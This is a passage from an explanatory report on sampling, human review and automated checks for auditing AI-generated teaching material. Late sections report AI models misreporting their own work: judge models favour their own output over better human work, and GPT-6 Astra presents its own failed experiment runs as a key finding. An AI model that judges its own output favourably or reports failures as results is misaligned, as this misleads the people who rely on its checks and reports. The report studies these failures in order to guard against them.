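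Inspectors can save time by reading items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues tried this on two real datasets, using a plan that aimed to accept datasets with a 1% error rate and reject those with 3%. Inspectors would have rejected the first dataset, which had an error rate of 6.4%, after 92 items on average, compared with a fixed sample of 585. The second had an error rate of 2%, between the two targets, so reaching a verdict took longer, at 462 items on average instead of 682, and the verdict varied from one simulated sample to the next.

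### Where the comparison with factories fails

Reviewers have to use their own judgment to decide whether an explanation is misleading, and they may disagree. In *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), human experts checked AI-written study advice for statements that conflicted with the instructions given to the model. On the first 81 items, their agreement was slightly worse than chance (κ = −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After they discussed the conflicts and refined their definition, they agreed on all of the next 81. If they had started counting before that discussion, the error rate would have depended largely on who read which item.

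An error rate of 0.5% may be fine for bullets, but in a shared bank of 10,000 questions it would mean 50 wrong questions, which could mislead thousands of nurses. Sampling tables cannot be used to decide what error rate is acceptable. For example, the tables in *7 CFR Part 43*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, cover acceptable levels from 0.065% to 15%.

Under the military standard in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the producer and the consumer agree on that level. The standard is meant for a series of lots, so that inspectors can switch to a stricter plan when quality drops. Learners usually have no say in the level, and a school that buys a single bank of items has no series to track. *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) recommends designing the plan around the consumer's risk when a lot is isolated or a defect is severe. That fits a school's position better, but reviewers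 have to read more.

A manufacturer loses money on every rejected lot, but a publisher can easily generate another 10,000 questions and keep trying until a bank passes. If every bank the model writes has an error rate of 2%, each has about a 10% chance of passing the plan above, even with a perfect reviewer. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 65%. The publisher would then release a bank that is no better than the ones it rejected. It should therefore record every failed attempt and require a change to the model, the prompt or the sources before it tries again.

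### Questions that share a source

The 10,000 questions probably came from far fewer prompts. Suppose the publisher gave the model 1,000 short source texts and asked for ten questions on each. If one text contains an outdated dose, several of its ten questions may repeat that dose.

If the expert draws 300 single questions at random from the whole bank, the earlier formulas still hold for that bank, however the errors are distributed. But she may prefer to pick 30 source texts and read all ten questions on each, because she then has to read only 30 texts. This saves time but tells her less, since the tenth question on a text adds little to what the first nine showed. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

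effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of questions read per source, and r is the correlation within a source. If r is 0, questions on the same source are no more likely to be right or wrong together than questions on different sources. If r is 1, the ten questions on a source are either all right or all wrong, so the expert has in effect read only 30 questions, one per source.

If r is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so 300 questions provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. If reviewers find no errors in the 300, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 3/81, or 3.7%, which means up to 370 wrong questions instead of 100. If reviewers detect only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 6%.

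The loss can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined tests of AI models that contain groups of related questions. In one reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the real standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score, was 3.05 times what the simple formula gave, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. Miller measured how well models answered the questions, not whether the questions were wrong, so the figure does not apply directly to error checking.

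A closer example is MMLU, a large set of human-written exam questions that researchers use to test AI models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the 14,042 questions contained errors, counting unclear wording as well as wrong answers. The experts found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions, but none in the questions they checked from nine other subjects, including philosophy and medical genetics.

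If an auditor had picked three subjects at random and read those 100 questions in each, the chance that all three would be among the nine clean subjects is about 1 in 350. If the errors were spread evenly, the chance of reading 300 questions without finding an error would be about 1 in 90 million. The correlation within subjects is only about 0.14, but with 100 questions per subject it reduces the effective sample from 300 to about 20.

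A publisher can avoid most of this loss by reading one or two questions from each of many sources. When the expert finds an error, she should read the other questions on that source. Reading them helps to fix the bank, but they should not count towards the estimated error rate, because she chose them for sharing a source with a faulty question.

Clustering also matters if the publisher wants to predict how good its next bank will be. Even a random sample of this bank covers only the source texts and model that produced it, and both may change.

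### Reading the most dangerous questions first

A random audit is as likely to pick a question about the history of nursing as one about a child's morphine dose. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, recommends acceptance sampling for metal coatings when inspection is expensive and the consequences of a defective article "are not serious". An error that could injure a patient doesn't meet that condition, so an expert should review every question that could contain such an error. ASTM also notes that inspecting everything is boring and tiring, which causes mistakes, so it helps to keep the list of these questions short.

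Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions concern doses, allergies and similar dangers. The expert reads all 500 and finds 15 errors. She then reads a random 300 of the other 9,500 and finds three.

| | Questions | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone | 500 | 500 | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 18 | 110 |

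Dividing 18 by 800 gives an error rate of 2.25%, about double what it should be, because dangerous questions make up most of what she read but only a twentieth of the bank. To correct this, the publisher multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size. The 1% rate among the other questions implies 95 errors. Adding the 15 among the dangerous questions gives 110, or 1.1% of the bank. Reviewing all 800 questions takes her about 27 hours.

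The estimate is still rough, because three errors in 300 are compatible with about 20 to 275 errors among the other 9,500 questions. The result for the dangerous questions has no sampling error, but it depends on her detection rate. If she catches 60% of errors, the 15 she found suggest that another ten remain, so a second reviewer for the dangerous questions might prevent more harm than a larger sample of the others.

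Weighting matters when an auditor samples some groups more heavily than others. In Gema and colleagues' audit, the plain average error rate across the 57 subjects was 5.9%. The weighted rate was 6.49%, partly because professional law makes up more than a tenth of all the questions and had 18 errors per 100.

Someone also has to decide which questions are dangerous, and may get it wrong, as with the electronics lesson that omits the charged capacitor. The random sample of other questions can reveal such mistakes. If the expert thinks that two of the 300 sampled questions belonged in the dangerous group, there are probably about 60 more among the 9,200 she has not read. The publisher should then revise its criteria and sort the questions again.

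### Why complaints cannot give the error rate

Learners' complaints can help find wrong questions, but they don't give the error rate of the whole bank. Suppose learners report 60 of the 10,000 questions, and the expert confirms that 30 are wrong. The bank's error rate can't be assumed to be 50%, because learners did not choose the 60 at random. The 30 confirmed errors show only that the rate is at least 0.3%.

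Complaints cannot show how far the true number of errors exceeds the number confirmed. If a question bank has 100 wrong questions and learners report 30% of them, the publisher confirms 30 errors. If the bank has 600 wrong questions and learners report 5%, the publisher also confirms 30. Subtle errors make the second case more likely, because learners often don't notice them.

Klie and colleagues warn that using automatic error detection to choose the sample can also bias the estimate. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that AI judges accepted some maths problems with no correct option and rejected some valid ones.

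The publisher can still use the complaints if it also samples the questions that nobody reported. If the expert reads a random 300 of the remaining 9,940 and finds two errors, that suggests about 66 errors in the 9,940. Adding the 30 confirmed errors gives about 96, or roughly 1% of the bank.

### Audits that researchers have published

A limited search of research papers found no published sampling plan for AI-written teaching material, though publishers or standards bodies may have one. The closest example was an expert review in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026). Eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses (university-level courses in American high schools) rated 446 AI-written exercises that had already passed an automated filter. They labelled about ten of them (2.2%) factually incorrect. If the 446 were a random sample, the 95% interval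 for the error rate would be about 1.1% to 4.1%, or 110 to 410 wrong exercises in a bank of 10,000.

The teachers labelled another 3.6% as having several valid answers and 5.6% as confusing, so the rate would be considerably higher under a broader definition of error. Only 37 of the exercises had ratings from more than one teacher, and agreement on those was moderate (κ = 0.54). Thirty-seven exercises are too few to show how many errors a single teacher missed.

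Other researchers have read every item instead of sampling. In the British classroom trial *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked all 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted and flagged five factual errors, or 0.1%. A random sample of 300 messages would have missed all five about two times in three. One error was a single wrong digit in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. For *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), one of the researchers, who also grades the course's real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam. Reading everything eliminated sampling error in both studies, but the counts still depend on what the readers noticed.

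*MisleadQA* (2026) has the best-specified audit, although it does not cover teaching material. It presents 959 questions for testing whether misleading context causes AI models to make mistakes. The questions were divided into five groups, and 150 were chosen by a fixed random procedure before anyone reviewed them. Two people answered the same three yes-or-no questions about each item, and an item passed only if both answered yes to all three. A publisher could use nearly all of this procedure for a question bank. Choosing the sample in advance would prevent staff from swapping out an awkward question or stopping early after a good run.

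*MisleadQA* reports an issue rate of 0.67%, from one failure among 150 items. The auditors sampled some groups more heavily than others, and weighting each group by its size lowers the rate to about 0.4%. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from a single failure. Even for a simple random sample of 150, the 95% interval would extend up to about 3.7%.

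## What expert reviewers catch and miss

Adjusting an audit's error count for missed errors requires knowing what share of errors the reviewer catches. Researchers usually measure this by giving reviewers material with known mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from scientific journals, whose editors were concerned about missed errors long before AI was used to write lessons.

### Journal referees and planted mistakes

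In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 people who reviewed papers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent each reviewer all three over the course of the study. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall.

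Individual reviewers differed widely in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

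These figures count the errors reviewers wrote down, and the reviewers may have noticed more. In another BMJ test, none of 300 reviewers reported more than five of eight planted errors. One of the 300 later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for others if the editors wanted. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, whereas someone checking a quiz has to find every wrong answer. A reviewer clearly told to list every error might therefore do better than 30%.

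Training reviewers helped a little, but the benefit was no longer evident six months later. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, found that the two trained groups reported 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors.

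### Doctors and teachers who edit AI drafts

Reviewers can catch many more errors when they already know what the text should say. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, clinicians who checked notes written by speech-recognition software cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare the note with her memory of the appointment. She may still miss omissions, because she has to notice that something is absent.

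Someone who reviews a lesson usually has no such memory to compare it with. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a tool that drafts lesson plans for under-resourced schools in India. Curators checked the plans for accuracy and corrected wrong answers, while teachers adapted them to their classes. Some curators edited more than others, but overall they changed little, which the researchers took as a sign that the content was generally reliable.

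*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that light editing can mean that reviewers did not look hard enough. A correction doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, either. The same article describes a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When they disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time.

Careful editing can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save, which gives reviewers a reason to skim. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and built a tool to compare AI-drafted replies with real ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

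### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the clearest example of expert review in live teaching, a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on the pupil's group. In about half of the chats, the tutor wrote the messages. In the others, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

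The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves. They accepted 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and modified the other 926. They made most of these edits for reasons other than factual accuracy. The most common reason was pacing, often because a pupil who had found the answer wanted to move on and LearnLM kept asking questions.

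Pupils learned well from the supervised model:

| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints on the first two measures, and LearnLM also clearly beat hints on the third. Its advantage of 5.5 percentage points over tutors working alone on the third measure is less certain (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better than tutors alone on this measure at 93.6%. No pupils used LearnLM unsupervised, so we cannot tell from the trial how much the checking contributed. The researchers measured progress only as far as the next unit on the same day.

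The five factual errors behind the 0.1% error rate mentioned earlier all come from drafts that tutors changed before sending. According to the paper's appendix, tutors flagged errors while categorising these modified drafts, so a wrong statement that a tutor accepted would not appear in the count. The five errors therefore give a rate of about 0.5% for the 926 modified drafts and no rate for the 2,691 accepted ones.

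The true error rate may still be very low. A tutor had read every accepted draft once, and LearnLM's task was easier than writing lessons from scratch because its prompt included the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's mistake. But the count omits any errors the tutors missed, and those are the ones that reached pupils.

A random audit of the accepted drafts could settle this. Maths teachers who had not tutored in the trial would read, say, 300 drafts, each with the question and the conversation so far. They would need the conversation because three of the five known errors were misdescriptions of it. In one, a pupil had chosen "Impossible" and LearnLM replied as though the pupil had chosen "Certain". A reviewer who read only the draft would have seen nothing wrong.

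If the accepted drafts were wrong as often as the modified ones, they would contain about 15 errors, and a sample of 300 would have roughly a four in five chance of including at least one. A single confirmed error would show that 0.1% is too low. A sample with no errors would be weaker evidence, since the accepted drafts could still contain about 25 errors. The messages are short, so reading them all would be better. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 22 hours.

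### Why people miss rare errors

The tutors noticed about one factual error for every 700 drafts. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss things that are rarer, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

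Signal detection theory, the usual way to analyse such tasks, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong items from correct ones. The criterion is how suspicious an item must look before she flags it.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 questions, of which 40 are wrong. Her suspicion follows a bell curve within each group, and its average is two standard deviations higher for wrong questions than for correct ones. The table below keeps her sensitivity the same and compares three thresholds for flagging a question, set at 1, 2 and 2.6 standard deviations above the average for correct questions.

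| Criterion | Wrong questions caught | Correct questions flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (1) | 34 | 152 | 158 |
| Strict (2) | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Very strict (2.6) | 11 | 4 | 33 |

A reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall by using the very strict criterion for flagging a question, but then misses 29 of the 40 wrong questions. If half the questions were wrong, the lenient criterion would give the fewest mistakes. It therefore makes sense to be stricter when errors are rarer, unless a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in teaching material.

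*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, with a standardised effect of 1.8 (researchers often call 0.8 large). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be inflated. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not significantly less affected than novices.

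Inattention may matter even more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People who rarely saw a target missed more of them, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in most of the analyses. Researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream, so this doesn't prove that mind wandering caused the misses. If it did, breaks and shorter sessions should help reviewers, but telling a tired reviewer to be more suspicious may not.

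### From images to sentences

The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical scans, X-rays of bags, objects, shapes and letters. Judging whether a sentence is true is a different task. People searching an image often miss a target because they never look directly at it. A reviewer will probably look at every line of a three-line question, but she can still stop early by reading the solution without working it out.

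People who review lessons also differ from people in these experiments in that they rarely find out what they missed. The shift towards a stricter criterion was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in real workplaces. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count more things as targets when real ones became scarce. A reviewer who has not seen a wrong question for an hour might similarly start to flag questions that are merely clumsy.

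Wandering attention seems more likely to carry over to reviewing, since anyone can reach the bottom of a page without taking it in, and Dewis and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. We can't assume that a reviewer of quiz questions will miss 30% of the errors because baggage screeners in a laboratory did, and she might miss more. Errors were not rare in the BMJ papers, which contained fourteen each, but reviewers still failed to report most of them.

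Fluent prose reduces a reviewer's sensitivity. The pathology reviewers' decisions, for example, varied with a question's clarity as well as its accuracy. If clear writing halves the gap in suspicion between wrong and correct questions, the reviewer with the strict criterion in the table will catch 6 of the 40 errors instead of 20.

Trust in the source has more effect on the criterion. By the end of the LearnLM trial, one tutor felt disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions, and the tutors' average comfort with AI tools had probably risen, from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. Such trust is a reasonable response to good drafts, but it may make a tutor less likely to question the next draft.

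Tutors may also take on more work. In an informal simulation after the trial, they could handle an average of 3.5 conversations at once with LearnLM's drafts, compared with 2.3 without. The researchers did not measure whether tutors missed more errors at that pace. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study in which clinicians evaluated AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure.

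### Solving the question first

A reviewer who reads the faulty solution of 12/x > 4 line by line may agree with each step. If she solves the problem herself before reading the solution, she will probably get 0 < x < 3 and see that her answer differs from the key. She can notice this without being suspicious of the solution, so the method should work even when errors are rare and the writing is good.

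There seems to be little direct evidence on how much it helps to have reviewers answer a question before they see the key. The dermatology experiment described earlier suggests that a reviewer may still drop a right answer when the key disagrees, because physicians who had answered alone gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI disagreed. The reviewing software should therefore record the reviewer's answer before showing her the key, and send any mismatch to another expert.

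This method takes longer than reading, and it won't help if the reviewer shares the misconception. It is also harder to apply to an explanation than to a question, but she could, for example, write down her own definition of a p-value before reading a paragraph on the subject, along with the conditions she expects it to mention.

### Checklists by type of error

Missing conditions are a good reason to use a checklist, because nothing on the page arouses suspicion. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Clinicians also find omissions hard to spot.

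A useful checklist would ask about each kind of error separately. Which country's rule is this? What is the guideline's date? Is there a case where the statement is wrong? *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a similar form for AI-drafted medical notes. Physicians used it to rate 356 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause. Their ratings can't show how many errors they overlooked.

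Cochrane found two experiments, covering 421 manuscripts, in which peer reviewers received emails reminding them to check the items on reporting checklists. The reminders probably had little or no effect on how complete the published reports were. But emails are easy to ignore, and this result doesn't show whether reviewers caught more errors. A form that reviewers have to fill in for each item might work better, though they could tick the boxes without thinking.

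### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one image-search study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the pairs in the study with no reduction worked together. Reviewers of teaching material should work separately, without seeing what the other has approved.

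Separate reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is 30. In general:

total = (A × B) / shared = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two reviewers found 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, so they found 25 different errors. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), which leaves about 5 unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in the second. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between 25 and about 36.

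The formula assumes that A is no more likely to find an error that B found than one that B missed. Subtle errors break that assumption. Suppose the material also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because both learned the same outdated rule. A still finds 20 errors, B finds 15 and they share 10, so the estimated total is still 30. The true total is 50, so 25 errors remain instead of the estimated 5.

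The estimate is also too low when hard errors are merely unlikely to be caught. Imagine 25 obvious errors that each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 100 subtle ones that each has a 10% chance of catching:

| | Errors | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 125 | 30 | 30 | 17 |

The formula gives 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53 errors in total. The reviewers have found 43 different ones, so the publisher would expect about 10 more, when in fact 82 remain. The large overlap makes both reviewers look thorough, but it consists almost entirely of obvious errors. Making a separate estimate for each type of error helps, although it leaves fewer errors in each group.

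Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should reduce their shared misses. Litvak's results show how much this can matter for AI reviewers: the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But if reviewers are very different, the formula's estimate can be too high because they share few findings. For example, a pharmacist may catch mostly wrong doses while a nurse catches mostly outdated procedures.

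The publisher also has to decide which findings are real errors before counting them, and experts may disagree. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) asked four experts to rate exam questions on medical imaging. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.18 on whether a question was appropriate and 0.07 on its teaching quality. Experts should find it easier to agree on whether a dose is correct than on whether a question is good.

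### Seeded errors

Many countries require airport security staff to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When a screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. A publisher could do something similar by planting errors in some of the questions it sends to a reviewer.

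Seeded errors are mainly for measuring a reviewer's detection rate, but they may also improve it. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback, and false alarms stayed very low. In a later experiment with 32 students, added targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and did not depend on the feedback alone.

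In another of the experiments, students looked for both a T and an O, and for some of them every added target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. If this carries over to reading, planting wrong calculations will not help a reviewer notice outdated guidance, so a publisher would have to plant every kind of error it wants reviewers to catch.

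Seeding material with known errors may not be the best use of an expert's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. If 10 of 1,000 questions contain errors, adding 50 questions with known errors would raise the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%, but it would also give the reviewer 50 more questions to read.

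The measured detection rate is only useful if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next. AI review systems did worse on real errors than on the seeded ones.

If seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, they can lead a publisher to underestimate the number of real errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, and she finds 30 real errors in a question bank. The publisher will divide 30 by 0.75 and conclude that the bank had 40 real errors, when it had 75.

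Real errors from earlier material make more realistic seeds, but those that a reviewer caught the first time may be the easy ones. Errors that a reviewer missed and that were found later are better. The publisher should keep a list of every seed and remove them all before release, including those the reviewer missed.

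## Checking the material with software and other AI models

An expert needs more than eight weeks to read the bank of 10,000 nursing questions. Software can check them all overnight, and if it checks each one separately, a long run of correct questions won't make it less likely to catch the next error. But it may miss the same kind of error every time.

A check is useful only if it can be right where the model that wrote the material was wrong, so its value depends on how independent it is of that model. Running code and recomputing answers with a solver are the most independent methods, followed by comparing claims with a named source. Generating the answer again and asking another model to judge are less independent. These two are hard to rank because a second model has different training but may be swayed by reading the finished text.

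### Running code

A programming lesson might state that `round(2.5)` gives 3 in Python, since most people learned at school to round halves up. Running the line reveals the error, however fluent the lesson is. The result is 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number.

Running code exposes programs that crash and stated outputs that are wrong, but only in the cases somebody tries. Suppose a lesson's program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrong about 1900. If the same model wrote the program and its tests, the tests may well omit 1900 because the model failed to account for the rule about centuries. The tests should therefore come from a different source.

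Some code gives the right output and still teaches a dangerous habit. The code in a database lesson might paste whatever a user types straight into a command. Every example would work, but an attacker could type something that deletes the data.

### Recomputing answers

A solver is a program that does algebra by fixed rules. Given 12/x > 4, it returns 0 < x < 3, which shows that the answer x < 3 is wrong. It can also find the bad step by solving each line of the working separately. The first line gives 0 < x < 3, but the next line, 12 > 4x, gives x < 3, so the mistake is in the step between them.

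Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, describes how Khan Academy, an online education provider, built a separate calculator for its GPT-4 tutor because the model tended to produce a likely number instead of working one out. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, but a calculator is cheap to run and always computes the answer.

A solver cannot catch an invalid rule that happens to give the right value. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 passes even a line-by-line check, because 16/64 equals 1/4.

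Word problems add another risk because someone has to turn the words into an equation. If a college has six students for every professor, people often write 6S = P, which is backwards. With 60 professors, the solver would solve that equation correctly and report 10 students instead of 360. If one model translates the problem for both the lesson and the check, both may contain the same mistake.

Software can check hints in a similar way if it already has a trusted solution. In *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 turned each step of a known solution into a question for the pupil and then answered it. The system kept the question only if the answer matched the known step. This removes hints that lead to the wrong quantity, but it would not catch a mistake in the original solution.

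### Comparing claims with a source

Software can check a lesson against an approved document by splitting the lesson into separate claims, finding the relevant passage for each, and comparing the two. This would have caught the wrong leak limit in the reactor safety document. Checking numbers doesn't require AI, because a short program can list every figure in the draft that doesn't appear in the source. The program will also flag figures that are correct but rounded or converted to other units, and it will miss a figure from the source that the draft gives for the wrong pump.

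Comparing a claim with a source passage usually takes a language model, which makes the check less independent. But deciding whether a passage supports a claim is easier than deciding whether the claim is true without one. If the software shows the passage beside the claim, an expert can also confirm the match quickly.

The comparison can't catch errors that are also in the source. It would have missed the wrong speed that appeared in both American's manual and Airbus's, and it would miss an outdated lesson that matched an outdated guideline.

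Software that checks only whether the source supports each sentence in a lesson will pass a lesson that leaves out a condition. To catch omissions, it also has to list the conditions in the source and look for each one in the lesson. The pilot's handbook would have failed this second check against the engineers' definition of manoeuvring speed.

Syed, who founded an education technology company, argues that AI teaching systems should trace their content to authoritative sources. In Syed's own test, a small model with such sources did better than leading models without them. But Syed's criteria reward traceability, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the lessons contained fewer errors.

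### Generating the answer again

Asking a model the same question several times exposes random errors but not systematic ones, which recur on nearly every run. The proportion of each depends on the subject. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested this with a December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to solve 75 maths problems so they could use its worked solutions as hints. About a third of the solutions were wrong, and all of these had both wrong steps and a wrong answer.

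The researchers then generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. The share of wrong answers fell to between 0% and 2% in three levels of algebra, but only from 29% to 13% in statistics. For about 3 of the 24 statistics problems, the model's most common answer was wrong.

Pardos and Bhandari concluded that algebra was ready for fully automatic generation of teaching content. That conclusion was optimistic because the result covered only about 50 algebra problems from three learning objectives. The method also compares only final answers, so it would miss a bad step that led to a correct answer.

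A later test on harder questions was much less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed coursework by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

High agreement among GPT-4.1's answers across repeated attempts was almost no indication that its most common answer was right. That answer was right in 52% of the cases with high agreement and in 48% of all cases. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options, so anyone who uses this method should shuffle the options between attempts.

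GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, but that doesn't necessarily make repetition a better check. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or more errors that they repeated on every attempt. If that still holds, repetition will miss a larger share of the errors in new material.

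### Asking another model to judge

A model can judge material that no solver can test, such as an explanation of why a treatment works. It may also be a better reviewer than a person. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. An editor can prefer a review without knowing which errors it missed. But Litvak's best AI reviewer caught a much larger share of the errors planted in its test than the BMJ's human reviewers caught of the major errors planted in theirs, although the papers and errors were different.

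The model that wrote the material is a poor choice of judge. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of six leading models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A publisher that asks a model to choose between the model's explanation and an expert's correction might therefore get the original error back.

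Waiting for a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model may also overlook its own failures when there is no human version for comparison. In a small pilot reported in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5 to write 100 wrong solutions, each containing a specified kind of error. The researchers judged that 18% did not match the request, while GPT-5 put the figure at 8%. For the hardest kind of error, the figures were 50% and 20%. The pilot measured whether GPT-5 could follow an instruction about errors, which is a different skill from spotting a false statement, but a model that misjudges whether it followed an instruction may also misjudge whether a statement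 is true.

Using another company's model should reduce the bias. It also helps to have the second model answer each question before it sees the key, for the same reason that an expert should.

Automated checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A checking program would make the same mistake if it counted a check that returned nothing as one that found no errors. The software should list such items as unchecked and rerun the checks.

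### Mistakes that different models share

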